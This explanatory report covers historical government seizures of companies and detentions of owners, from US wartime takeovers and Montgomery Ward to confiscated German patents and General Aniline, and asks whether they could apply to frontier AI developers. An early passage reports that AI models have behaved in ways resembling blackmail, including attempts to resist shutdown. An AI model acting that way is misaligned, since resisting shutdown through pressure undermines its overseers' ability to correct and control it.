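# State seizure of companies and detention of their owners in emergencies, and whether the precedents apply to AI developers

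## What counts as seizure or detention, and what counts as an emergency?

Governments have taken over companies and confined owners and inventors many times, mostly during wars and economic crises, but none has done either on the grounds that a company's product might wipe out humanity. Neither the United States nor China had formally seized a leading AI company by mid-2026, when The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* described both governments as closer to steering such companies than to owning them.

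The question of seizure arises for AI developers because they describe their own product as dangerous. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, told investors in October 2026 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). In the same filing, it acknowledged that AI models, its own among them, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist shutdown (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Lawyers write such passages partly to protect a company from later lawsuits, so these passages are poor evidence of how large the danger is. But executives have made similar statements where no securities law required them. On November 30, 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that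 something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a US government power to halt development temporarily. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of private hands.

### What a frontier AI developer holds

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are American examples. Training means repeatedly running huge amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting the program's internal numbers until its output becomes useful. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer's help.

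Seizing an AI developer differs from seizing a steel mill. A government that posts soldiers at the mill's gate controls the steel, but model weights can sit in several data centres at once, and a thief can copy them without removing the originals. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to the models than the US government has. If so, seizing a company to keep its technology at home would come too late for the models already copied.

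Besides the files, the company needs computers, which often belong to someone else, and engineers who can build the next model. jhallard, who did technical work at such a company for a few years, warns in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* against picturing it as a steel foundry, because these organizations are fickle and hard to command from outside.

Even legal control can be separate from ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's carries any right to profits. A government that acquired every ordinary share would therefore have the right to the profits but still not choose most of the directors. So "taking the company" could mean taking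 the weights, the machines, the shares or the votes, and a state might get one of these without the others.

### Measures against property

The examples below all concern Vantry, an AI developer, and its founder, Mara Holt, both invented. The measures run roughly from lightest to heaviest for the owner.

| Measure | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled production | Orders a company to make or supply something, on pain of penalties, and leaves it in its owners' hands | The defence ministry orders Vantry to serve the army before its other customers and fines it for every day of delay. |
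| Trusteeship | Exercises the owner's voting and management rights, through a state body or a court's appointee, without taking title | A regulator votes Holt's shares for six months and picks new directors; Holt still owns the shares. |
| Requisition | Runs or uses private property for a time while ownership stays where it was | Officers run Vantry's data centre until a ceasefire, then hand it back. |
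| Vesting | Transfers enemy or foreign property to the government by executive order, usually in war | The president signs an order taking the 30% of Vantry that an investor in an enemy country holds. |
| Nationalization | Becomes the lasting owner of a company or industry, with or without compensation | Parliament makes the state Vantry's permanent owner and pays the shareholders. |
| Confiscation | Takes property and pays nothing for it | The government takes Vantry's shares and weights, and Holt gets no money. |

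The biggest step is from requisition to vesting, when title passes from the owner to the state. Until then, the owner can expect the property back. "Seizure" here means trusteeship and every measure below it in the table, because each removes either control or ownership. Compelled production removes neither, so it doesn't count as seizure. The best-known American instrument for it is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give defense orders priority and direct some private production.

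A state that permanently takes a company and pays its owners nothing has both nationalized and confiscated it, because nationalization refers to who owns the company afterwards and confiscation to whether the former owners were paid. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the clause does not limit the kinds of property the government may take, which can include patents, copyrights and company stock as well as land. In his simplified example, a company has 100 million shares of a single class, trading at $2, and the government gains control by taking them all for $200 million. The calculation is harder for a company with several classes of share, such as Anthropic, because voting rights and rights to profits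 are no longer held in the same proportions.

Some powers fit none of the six headings. A freeze is milder than vesting because the owner keeps title but cannot move or sell the property. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* describes how the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on threats from abroad, to block any transaction in which a foreign country or national has an interest, including a transfer of model weights. An order to stop is the opposite of compelled production. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that under the "AI Kill Switch Act", which members of the US House proposed in July 2026, officials could order a company to shut down a model that puts human life or the economy at risk. Under such an order, Holt would keep Vantry, its weights and its staff,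 but she would lose the use of what may be the company's most valuable asset, possibly for good. An owner in that position might see little difference between the order and a taking.

Soft nationalization is lighter still. The state gains control through contracts, licences, reporting duties or shareholdings, without taking the company over. The Cairo Review treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum and argues that soft nationalization is already under way in Washington. The line between the two is less clear when the state's shareholding is large. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would levy a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI firms (Fortune, 2026). Shareholders would probably call this confiscation, and the classification would matter because a government owes compensation for a taking but not for a tax.

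### Measures against persons

A government can also leave the company alone and act on the people who run it.

| Measure | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from management | Forces a person out of a post and leaves her otherwise free | A ministry tells Vantry's board to dismiss Holt, and it does. |
| Exit ban | Forbids a person to leave the country | Border police turn Holt back at the airport; she returns to her office. |
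| House arrest | Confines a person to her home | Police guard Holt's door and take her phone. |
| Preventive detention | Confines a person for what she might do, without a criminal conviction | The interior minister has Holt held because she might give the weights to a rival state. |
| Criminal arrest | Takes a person into custody on suspicion of a particular offence | Police arrest Holt for exporting weights without a licence. |

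If detention means confinement, only house arrest, preventive detention and criminal arrest count. Someone under an exit ban can still go to work, which can be what the state wants if it fears losing her knowledge. An exit ban on a few senior engineers might secure more of an AI developer's value than taking over its offices would.

The last two rows could arguably trade places. A criminal case may end in prison, but the state has to name an offence and prove it, and the accused can answer the charge. A person in preventive detention is held on a prediction about her future conduct, which is hard to rebut. A government can also easily disguise preventive detention as an ordinary arrest. If it fears what Holt might do next year, it can charge her with a tax offence from five years ago. Anyone counting cases of detention "for" a technology therefore has to look for the motive behind the stated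 charge, and will sometimes be guessing.

### Three kinds of emergency

Governments that use these measures normally plead an emergency, a word that covers at least three different situations.

War, or the threat of it, is the most familiar kind of emergency. The danger comes from an enemy, and the company matters because the state needs its output or wants to keep it from the enemy. If the army uses Vantry's models to plan its supply lines, the government may requisition the data centre without believing that the models are dangerous to anyone at home.

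In an economic or supply breakdown, the state steps in to keep a company running when it is about to go bankrupt or when a dispute has halted something the country cannot do without. Some people have already proposed this ground for seizing AI companies. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the government should take the companies if investors abandon them. This argument is based on commercial failure, so it would hold even if the models were harmless.

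The remaining kind of emergency is a danger from the technology itself. An AI product could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because nobody can control it, even if the company is solvent, its owners are cooperative and the country is at peace. The Kill Switch proposal addresses this kind of emergency. According to CNA, senators were also addressing it in September 2026, when they were debating whether the government should be able to block the release of unsafe models, with a right for companies to challenge the decision in federal court.

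An emergency caused by a dangerous AI model is the hardest kind to recognize. A war starts with a declaration or an invasion, and a failing company runs out of cash on a particular day. A dangerous model might give no comparable signal before it does damage, so a government would have to act on forecasts and test results that experts dispute. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects comparisons between AI hardware and atomic bombs, and worries that they push governments to treat an ordinary commercial technology as a weapon. The Cairo Review raises the same concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) takes the danger seriously but argues that the chance of disaster depends on the choices developers and governments make. If he is right, whether there is an emergency depends partly on how the company behaves, which is not true of an invasion.

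The law may not recognize it either. The emergency powers that Redwood Research discusses require an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood expects a broad reading of that phrase to cover the danger of frontier AI slipping out of American control. The phrase applies less naturally to a model that endangers people from a data centre in their own country.

Real crises would probably mix the three. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington toward tighter control. Two concern military rivalry, namely the armed forces coming to depend on frontier models and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The others are a model that crosses a recognized threshold of danger, in hacking or biology for instance, and a major training run that officials learn about too late. Its list for Beijing includes a crisis over Taiwan, a serious misuse incident, and a company that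 becomes indispensable while resisting state guidance. The last of these is disobedience by a company the state needs, which is hardly an emergency in the ordinary sense. Both lists are one analyst's forecast, and neither government has endorsed them.

### What "existential" has meant

When leaders in past crises called a threat existential, they meant that conquest or economic or political collapse might destroy the state. Anthropic's warning to investors is about a threat to humanity. No past seizure or detention was a response to a risk of that kind, so the precedents all involve smaller dangers and apply only by analogy.

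Fear for the state and fear for the species differ in more than scale, and can even call for opposite actions. A state that takes a factory in wartime generally wants more of what the factory makes, whereas a state that believed a technology might kill everyone would want less of it, or none, until somebody could make it safe. A government that learned of a rival's breakthrough might seize its own AI developers to speed them up, but a government worried about extinction ought to want them to slow down. Amodei expresses both concerns in one essay, where he wants the frontier to slow down but rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

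Past cases can therefore show how far governments go when they fear for themselves. We can only infer from those cases whether governments would go as far over a danger that their own experts dispute and that falls on all countries alike.

### Five questions for comparing cases

The cases differ so much in country, century and industry that a comparison needs fixed points. Five questions supply them.

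1. What set off the act? The official reason may differ from the real one, and a single case may involve more than one kind of emergency. A wartime seizure over a pay dispute is weaker evidence about dangerous technology than a peacetime seizure over the technology itself, even if the wartime company made weapons.

2. Had the target refused an order? If governments mostly seize companies that have defied them, a cooperative developer has little to fear, however dangerous its product. The Cairo Review expects Washington to turn to outright nationalization only after lighter controls have failed or a crisis has struck. A case in which the state took a fully compliant company would count against the idea that obedience protects.

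3. Which law did the government use? jhallard assumes that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the rules, in which case the statute book is a poor guide to whether a seizure will happen. It still affects who can review the act and how long it may last. It also matters whether the power existed beforehand or the government made it for the occasion.

4. What did the state pay? Full payment turns a seizure into something like a forced sale, while a token sum brings it close to confiscation. The price also limits what a government will attempt. Anthropic's target valuation for its share sale was $1.4 trillion, and Porcaro suggests that the government might get control for far less. For a detained person, the equivalent is whether she later received damages or an apology.

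5. How did it end? A requisition differs from a nationalization only if the owner gets the property back, and on the day the officers arrive nobody can be sure of that. The same goes for a detention that officials call temporary. Some acts end because the emergency passes and others because a court strikes them down, and only a court's ruling shows that the law could restrain the state while it still wanted to act.

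## When has the United States taken over companies in wartime?

During the two world wars, American presidents took over factories, mines, railroads and other businesses about 70 times, and nearly always gave them back. U.S. Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter attached a list of these takeovers to his opinion in the 1952 case that ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. It has 11 entries for the First World War and 59 for the Second, up to Japan's surrender in August 1945. The list counts takeovers rather than companies, so one entry may be a single machine shop and another the country's coal mines. Almost all the takeovers were requisitions, in which the owner kept title.

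### How a seizure usually went

The procedure for seizing companies was most settled after June 1943, when Congress, alarmed by a coal strike, passed the War Labor Disputes Act, usually called the Smith-Connally Act. If federal conciliators could not settle a dispute between a union and an employer over pay or the union's standing, it went to the National War Labor Board, whose twelve members were drawn equally from employers, unions and the public. The board heard both sides and issued an order. If one side refused to comply, the board could refer the case to the president, who might appeal to that side personally. If that failed, he signed an order declaring that the dispute was harming the war effort and naming a department to take possession of the company.

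An officer or official then went to the plant and kept it running on the existing terms of employment, which only the board could change. Under the act, as Frankfurter summarized it, the government had to return the plant within 60 days after output recovered, and it owed the owner fair compensation. The officer often had little to manage. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman 1959), the Army's official history, reports that in most seizures the company cooperated and kept running the plant as the Army's agent.

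Very few disputes got that far. The board and its branches handled about 362,000 disputes and wage cases between January 1942 and October 1944 and sent 31 to the president, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945). A company normally had several chances to back down before any soldiers arrived.

President Franklin Roosevelt had been seizing plants for two years before the act became law. Frankfurter lists eight of these earlier labor seizures, and in each one the president's order cited no specific statute. For the three before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt pointed to the companies' defense contracts and to the government's ownership of equipment or unfinished work in the plants. A 1940 law did let him take a plant whose owner refused to give government orders priority, but the later act fitted most of these cases better.

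### The First World War

President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads on December 28, 1917, because of labor trouble, congestion and poor service to the war effort. A 1916 law let the president take over any transport system in time of war. The government raised wages, changed operating practices and kept the lines until March 1, 1920, almost sixteen months after the armistice. Wilson took over the telegraph lines in July 1918, under a resolution of Congress that also covered telephones, undersea cables and radio, and returned them a year later. In September 1918 the War Department seized Smith & Wesson, the Massachusetts gunmaker, and had a government corporation run it until the end of January 1919. The government seized the telegraph lines and Smith & Wesson because of labor trouble, and it stopped discrimination against union members at both.

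Four smaller seizures are less familiar and perhaps more worrying for an obedient company. The War Department took the premises of a carpet maker in Lowell, Massachusetts, for a cartridge company to use. In Hoboken, New Jersey, it took property from a land company, a maker of motor appliances and the Jewel Tea Company for the arms maker Remington. The government took the property because it wanted the space, and Frankfurter records no strike or refused order in any of the four cases. An AI developer with a large data centre could likewise lose its building to somebody else's war work without having defied anyone.

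Several of the wartime laws let an owner who was dissatisfied with the president's offer collect 75% of it and sue for the rest. Even so, a review of Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* describes American business as hostile to war after years of seizures, regulation and a tax on excess profits.

### Strikers, managers and bad management

Roosevelt made his first seizure of this kind in June 1941, six months before Pearl Harbor, to end a strike. North American Aviation, in Inglewood, California, was making about a fifth of the country's military planes. Wage talks with the United Automobile Workers collapsed in late May, and the workers walked out on June 5. The Army took over the plant on June 9, and the strike ended the next day. The government returned the plant on July 2, after the company and the union had agreed on a raise.

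At Air Associates, a New Jersey supplier of aircraft parts, the main obstacle was the management. The union won an election in June 1941, but the company kept contesting the result and would not cooperate with federal mediators. The Army threatened to cancel its contracts but found it could not quickly buy the parts elsewhere. At the end of October it seized the plant, sending in 2,100 soldiers with machine guns and fixed bayonets, according to Time. The magazine also reported that the Army refused to return the plant unless the company dismissed its president, F. Leroy Hill, and a vice president, and that the directors fired both men.

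Hill's successor disliked the union's demands as much as Hill had, but he was willing to meet its representatives. They signed a contract on December 26, and the Army left three days later. Fairchild and Grossman add that the company fell behind on production again within three months and recovered only when the old management regained control in April 1942. The government had removed a chief executive and secured labor peace, but the new management was apparently less competent.

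In April 1942 the government seized Brewster Aeronautical's aircraft plants in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, mainly because the company was performing poorly. Frankfurter gives inefficient management, unused capacity and late deliveries as the reasons, though a congressional investigation also suspected labor trouble. During the seizure, which lasted about a month, a new board and new officers took over, and the majority shareholders set up a two-and-a-half-year voting trust in favor of the new president. This arrangement resembles trusteeship, and it continued for more than two years after the government returned the factories.

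Later in 1942 Roosevelt seized the plant of the S. A. Woods Company of Boston, which was making shells at full capacity but had rejected a War Labor Board order on its union contract. The company's president and vice president held a controlling interest, so the Army could not expect a change of management like the one at Air Associates. It hired another private firm, a Texas maker of cotton machinery, to run the business for the rest of the war. The Army stayed even after it could buy the shells more cheaply elsewhere, partly because closing the plant would have undermined the government's labor policy.

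The link with military need was weaker still at the leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, which the Army seized in November 1943 after a quarrel between two unions led to a strike. Their leather was going into pocketbooks and other civilian goods. In an internal memorandum quoted by Fairchild and Grossman, the Army acknowledged that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such" and that the purpose was to enforce the wartime ban on strikes. Officials told the public that they were protecting production, so the reasons stated in other seizure orders may not be the real ones either.

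### Montgomery Ward

Montgomery Ward was the country's second-largest mail-order business and had more than 600 stores. Its three factories produced less than 2% of what it sold. But it had filed 35,466 applications for priority access to scarce goods, telling the government that its customers were farmers and defense workers. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) recounts that its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and the New Deal, Roosevelt's program of economic reform.

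The dispute began in 1942, when the War Labor Board ordered Ward to accept contract terms with the union at its Chicago warehouse. Avery would obey only if the president told him to. Roosevelt did, and Avery gave in under protest. When the contract ran out in December 1943, Ward refused to renew it, saying the union no longer represented most of the workers. The board ordered an extension until it could check whether that was true. Ward refused this too, and on April 12, 1944, the union called a strike that 5,500 people joined.

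Roosevelt telegraphed both sides on April 23. The union went back to work, but Ward continued to defy the government, and on April 25 Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize the company's Chicago properties.

Attorney General Francis Biddle had supplied the legal argument three days earlier. The Smith-Connally Act covered plants and facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining", and Biddle concluded that it applied to Ward. He also argued that the president's constitutional powers were sufficient without the act, since the military effort in a modern war depends on a stable civilian economy. Secretary of War Henry Stimson did not want to help and had pleaded with Roosevelt not to turn soldiers into shop clerks.

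A Commerce official arrived on April 26, followed by a US marshal, eight deputies and almost four dozen soldiers. Avery refused to cooperate. He came to work as usual the next morning, and Attorney General Biddle, who had flown to Chicago to see him, could not get him to leave. In the account in the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018), Avery shouted, "To hell with the government!" Biddle told two soldiers to carry him out. Avery, his arms folded, yelled "You New Dealer!" at Biddle as they lifted him. Newspapers across the country ran a photograph of the scene on their front pages.

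The seizure achieved little. Avery went on managing most of the company's affairs by telephone. About 60% of Americans told Gallup the takeover was a mistake, the House set up an investigation, and one senator from Roosevelt's own party asked whether Biddle wanted to be an American Himmler. On May 9 the union won its election by a wide margin and the government left, but Ward still refused the contract terms.

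By December 1944 the dispute had spread, and Ward was rejecting board orders in Detroit, Denver, New York, St. Paul, Portland and San Rafael. A strike in Detroit had become violent, and workers in war plants threatened to join it. The board, including its employer members, unanimously reported the company to the president. In a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, Roosevelt condemned "strikes by employers against their Government" as well as strikes by workers. On December 28 soldiers took over Ward properties in several cities.

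This time the Army had the job, against its wishes, because the Commerce Department had done so badly in the spring. It impounded the company's records, dismissed store managers who would not cooperate and took over additional sites it needed to run the ones it already held. For months it hesitated to impose the union's main demands because it was waiting for the courts to rule.

The government had itself asked a federal court to declare the seizure legal. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (N.D. Ill. 1945), Judge Sullivan rejected both of Biddle's grounds for the seizure but let the Army stay while the government appealed. The Supreme Court declined to take the case before the appeals court had decided it.

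In June 1945 the Seventh Circuit reversed Sullivan by two votes to one. The decision depended on whether a shop engages in "production". The majority borrowed a definition from an earlier labor law that included handling and transporting goods, and read the word so broadly that children collecting waste paper for the war effort would count as producers. Because the two judges found that the statute authorized the seizure, they did not decide whether the president could have acted without a statute.

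Ward appealed to the Supreme Court, but the war was over. The government returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945, the day before its reply was due. On November 5, in *Montgomery Ward & Co., Inc. et al. v. United States* (1945), the Court vacated the appeals court's judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. Waxman and Weitzman think the government would probably have won on the statute. Ward's owners lost control of the properties for almost ten months and never got a final answer on whether the seizure was lawful.

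### Causes and lengths

Sorting Frankfurter's 70 entries by the main reason he gives produces the following totals.

| Main reason | First World War | Second World War, to August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor dispute | 3 | 51 |
| Refusal to fill a compulsory order or accept the government's price | 2 | 1 |
| Poor management, weak finances, or late or faulty work | 1 | 6 |
| Suspected bribery | 0 | 1 |
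| Premises wanted for another manufacturer | 4 | 0 |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 |
| Danger from the product | 0 | 0 |

So 57 of the 70 seizures were responses to a labor dispute or a refused order. Frankfurter records a stoppage in 41 of the 51 labor cases from the Second World War. In most of the other ten, including Woods, one side had rejected a board ruling while work continued. He also counts the seizure of Ward's in Chicago among the ten, presumably because the strikers had already returned to work.

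None of the 70 seizures concerned a product that officials thought too dangerous to leave in private hands. The nearest case is probably a Remington Rand plant that made parts for the Norden bombsight, a device for aiming bombs. The Navy ran the plant for ten months because the parts were poor and late. Frankfurter's list covers only plants and facilities, so it leaves out the wartime seizure of German patents.

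Seizures over labor disputes in the Second World War typically lasted about three months. Two of them, at Toledo machine shops and a Cleveland electric company, lasted two days, while the government held the Toledo, Peoria & Western Railroad for three and a half years. Seizures for bad performance tended to last longer, presumably because it takes longer to fix a badly run company than to end a strike. Six of the eight wartime seizures unrelated to labor lasted ten months or more.

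Truman continued to seize companies after the surrender, using a power in the Smith-Connally Act that lasted until the end of 1946. He took over refineries with half the country's capacity, the meatpacking industry, the railroads and the soft-coal mines. The Independent Institute counts 28 industrial properties that he seized in labor disputes between April 1945 and August 1946.

### Output under government control

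Most of the favorable assessments of seizure come from insiders. Fairchild and Grossman, writing for the Army, call it "an unqualified success" at keeping up production, though they say it enforced labor policy only while the seizure lasted. Chalmers and Derber (1950), who had both held government posts in wartime labor relations, consider it essential in the few plants where one side would not accept a board decision (*Problems and Policies of Dispute Settlement and Wage Stabilization*). But according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*, many workers, union leaders, industrialists and politicians at the time thought the act useless or an abuse of presidential power.

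There is decent evidence that seizure got people back to work. When the Salem tanneries reopened under the Army, 82% of the workforce turned up. But in at least eight of the wartime cases, including coal mines and Philadelphia's transit system, a stoppage continued after the government took possession.

It is much harder to tell whether officials could run a company well. A plant that has been on strike will produce more once the strike ends, whoever is in charge, and usually the old managers were still in charge. The few companies that the Navy ran with its own people for months or years would be a better test, but Frankfurter gives no production figures for them. These were also mostly plants with an established product and a waiting customer. Restarting such a plant is easier than inventing a new product, which is a large part of a frontier AI developer's work.

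### What happened to the executives

Managers who defied the government usually lost their jobs, as Hill did at Air Associates. Avery kept his position, and the soldiers who carried him out did not arrest him. The government later brought a civil suit against Ward and sixteen of its officers, but it sought an injunction and could not send anyone to prison merely for having resisted the seizure.

The United States seized Triumph Explosives in October 1942 after $1.4 million in overpayments, which Frankfurter presumes were bribes to procurement officers. The company's executives were then indicted, the only such indictments he mentions. The charges concerned money rather than the explosives, and he does not say whether anyone went to jail.

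The government sometimes treated workers more harshly than owners. When machinists in San Francisco resisted working overtime in 1944, it canceled their draft deferments, gasoline rations and right to referrals for other jobs. Fairchild and Grossman describe the drafting of strike leaders as openly punitive and compare it to the punishment of deserters.

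## When have governments taken a company for its technology?

Governments have occasionally taken a company, or its patents, to obtain an invention or keep it out of foreign hands. The main cases date from the two world wars and the years just after them. Officials worried about who would control dyes, radio transmitters or jet engines, and rarely about whether these products were safe. The exception was atomic energy, which the US government considered too dangerous for private ownership. But the government had developed that technology itself, so there were almost no private owners to take it from.

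| Case | Trigger | Legal tool | Payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German chemical patents, 1917–1921 | War and dependence on German dyes | Trading with the Enemy Act | The buyer paid the government about $271,000 | American firms took licenses; the sale survived in court |
| US radio stations, 1917–1920 | War | Radio law of 1912 | The law promised just compensation | Stations went back to private hands in March 1920 |
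| American Marconi, 1919 | A British bid for a new transmitter | None; the Navy used persuasion | Cash for the British holding, RCA shares for the rest | RCA took over the business |
| General Aniline & Film, 1942–1965 | Suspected German control | Trading with the Enemy Act | Part of the sale price, 23 years later | The government sold it for over $329 million |
| Short Brothers, 1943 | Poor management of bomber production | Defence regulation | Market price of the shares | State ownership until 1989 |
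| Power Jets, 1944 | Control of jet-engine research | Purchase under pressure | £135,500 | The inventor and many engineers left |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | The atomic bomb | Atomic Energy Act | Just compensation for the few private owners | Companies returned under license from 1954 |

### German chemical patents

American textile mills and drugmakers depended on German chemicals before the First World War. German firms received 70% of the US patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910 (Moser and Voena, 2012, *Compulsory Licensing*). A British blockade then cut off German dyes, and the price of indigo more than tripled between 1914 and 1917.

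In October 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which put an official called the Alien Property Custodian in charge of enemy-owned property in the United States. At first he was mainly a caretaker, though American firms could use enemy patents that helped the war effort. In March 1918 Congress let him sell what he held as though he owned it, and in November, a week before the armistice, it extended the confiscation to all enemy-owned patents. The first Custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, wanted to stop German industry from recovering its American markets after the war.

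Between 1919 and 1921 the Custodian's office sold the patents to the Chemical Foundation, a company backed by the American chemical industry. The price was about $271,000, or roughly $60 a patent, according to the trial court's opinion, published by vLex. The Foundation had to license the patents on equal and reasonable terms and let the government use them for free. It later collected nearly $700,000 in royalties. Francis Garvan, who had succeeded Palmer as Custodian, was also the Foundation's president, so he was on both sides of the sale.

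The government later sued to get the patents back, charging that dye and chemical companies had instigated the seizure to gain a monopoly, according to the Third Circuit's *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1925). A trial judge rejected the claim, Time's *Public Interest* reported, and the government lost both its appeals. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926) that Congress could confiscate enemy property without paying for it. An American-owned AI developer, unlike the German firms, would have a right to just compensation.

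### Invention after the patent seizures

Economists have used the episode to test whether taking patents discourages invention. Moser and Voena studied the American side by sorting 128,953 US chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow categories. American firms had licensed at least one seized patent in 336 of them. The study compared how much patenting by Americans grew after the war in those 336 categories and in the rest. Tariffs and better scientific training should have helped both groups, so any difference in growth points to the licenses.

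American patenting grew about 20% more in the licensed categories than in others. French inventors, who could not get the licenses, showed no such effect, which makes a general boom in those fields a less likely explanation. But when Moser and Voena counted each patent only under its primary category, the difference fell to 8% and was no longer statistically significant, although categories with more licenses still gained more. American firms chose which patents to license, which could have biased the estimate. Moser and Voena checked for this by using all the patents that firms could have licensed, and concluded that their estimate was more likely too low than too high.

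The largest increase in patent applications did not begin until around 1928, six to nine years after the Foundation had granted most of the licenses. Having the right to make a chemical apparently did not mean knowing how to make it. During a court case in 1923, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, could not make a gout drug from the confiscated German patents. BASF had left critical details of its ammonia process out of its patent application, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process. Du Pont's own licenses raised its patenting about four times as much as licenses held by other firms did, which suggests that people learned mostly by making the product themselves.

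*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) examines the effect on German inventors, using 79,591 chemical patents issued in Germany with application dates from 1900 to 1930. It compares 101 research fields in which American firms had licensed German patents with 111 in which they had not. After 1918, German inventors applied for 2.97 more patents a year in the licensed fields than in the others. The average in the licensed fields had been 10.77, so this was an increase of 28%.

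Some of the extra patents were probably of little value. German patent holders had to pay rising fees to keep a patent in force, and among patents they kept for at least five years the increase was only 17%. Patenting may also have been growing slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918. But *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017), the later version of the study, still found a 30% increase among German firms whose inventions Americans had licensed. The 2015 paper found the largest gains where there had been little competition, so the threat of new rivals may have pushed the German firms to invent more.

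These are good studies of forced licensing, but they offer little evidence about taking over a working company. Bayer had owned 551 of the licensed patents, more than any other firm, but it kept its laboratories and chemists in Germany, so it could respond to the loss by inventing something new. A company whose laboratories and staff are under government control might not be able to do that, or its best people might not want to. The American firms were also catching up with a foreign leader, so their progress doesn't show whether a leading firm would stay ahead after a government took it over.

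A government that obtained an AI developer's weights would not need ten years to learn how to use them. The chemists' experience is more relevant to training a better model, which would take knowledge that the engineers may never have written down.

### General Aniline & Film

In 1942 the US government used the same law to take General Aniline & Film, a working technology company that made dyes, photographic film and blueprint equipment. The German chemical cartel I. G. Farben had organized it in New York in 1929 and given control of it to a Swiss company, later known as Interhandel.

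According to Time's *Strange Doings at Aniline*, the Treasury began in January 1942 by firing five senior executives, all German-born US citizens, freezing their funds and forbidding them to communicate with their former employees. The company, which was supplying 90% of the khaki dye for American uniforms, protested that this would disrupt production. The Treasury thought less senior staff could keep the plants going, and in Time's words would "rather wreck the company than take further chances". It had found that three German citizens at the company's film plant had developed footage of secret tank tests. Other employees, many of them German-born, had inspected defense plants to install blueprint equipment. This showed that employees had opportunities to do harm, but the magazine reported no actual sabotage.

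The government took ownership of almost all of the company's shares in February and April 1942, and the Treasury chose a four-man board to replace what remained of the old one, according to Time's *Clean Slate at Aniline*. The company was by far the biggest of the 434 enemy companies that the United States seized during the war, and the one it kept longest, according to Time. By 1957 the company had assets of $163 million. American industry as a whole grew strongly in those years, so the company's growth is only weak evidence that officials managed it well.

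Interhandel sued in 1948, arguing that the shares were neutral Swiss property. Lower courts dismissed the suit, the Supreme Court revived it in 1958, and Switzerland tried and failed to bring the dispute before the International Court of Justice. In 1962 Congress authorized the government to sell the company before the ownership dispute ended. The parties settled two years later. The American Society of International Law's *Settlement of Interhandel Case* (1964) reports that the government kept the proceeds from 11% of the seized shares and split the rest equally with Interhandel, which also owed the government $23.9 million for taxes and other expenses. The Court of Claims' *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States* (1971) reports that the government sold the shares in 1965 for over $329 million. That would have left Interhandel with roughly $120 million.

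The 1971 case was about a second company, General Dyestuff, which sold General Aniline's dyes. The Custodian had also seized its shares in 1942, and the government maintained that the American shareholders were a front for Farben. The Court of Claims found that they were not. Ernest Halbach, a native-born American, had bought a majority of the shares in 1939 and really owned them. He died in 1958, and Congress had to pass special legislation before the former owners and their heirs could sue for $22.2 million plus interest. They won 29 years after the seizure.

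An AI developer with large foreign investors might draw similar suspicion. If officials mistook an American shareholder for a foreign government's agent, courts might eventually correct the mistake, but by then the company's models would be decades out of date.

### The Navy and American Marconi

The US Navy wanted control of radio before the country entered the First World War. In December 1916 Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years. American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company, led the opposition. It was the only important radio operating company left in the country, and it later failed to show that Americans owned even half its stock. The bill was still in committee when the United States entered the war, according to Howeth (1963) in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*.

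The U.S. Navy gained temporary control of commercial radio stations during the First World War without new legislation. A 1912 U.S. law required every radio license to let the president close or take over the station in wartime, "upon just compensation to the owners". President Wilson invoked the law on April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the war, in an order reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917). The Navy then took over 59 commercial stations. This was a requisition, so the Navy's control should have ended with the war.

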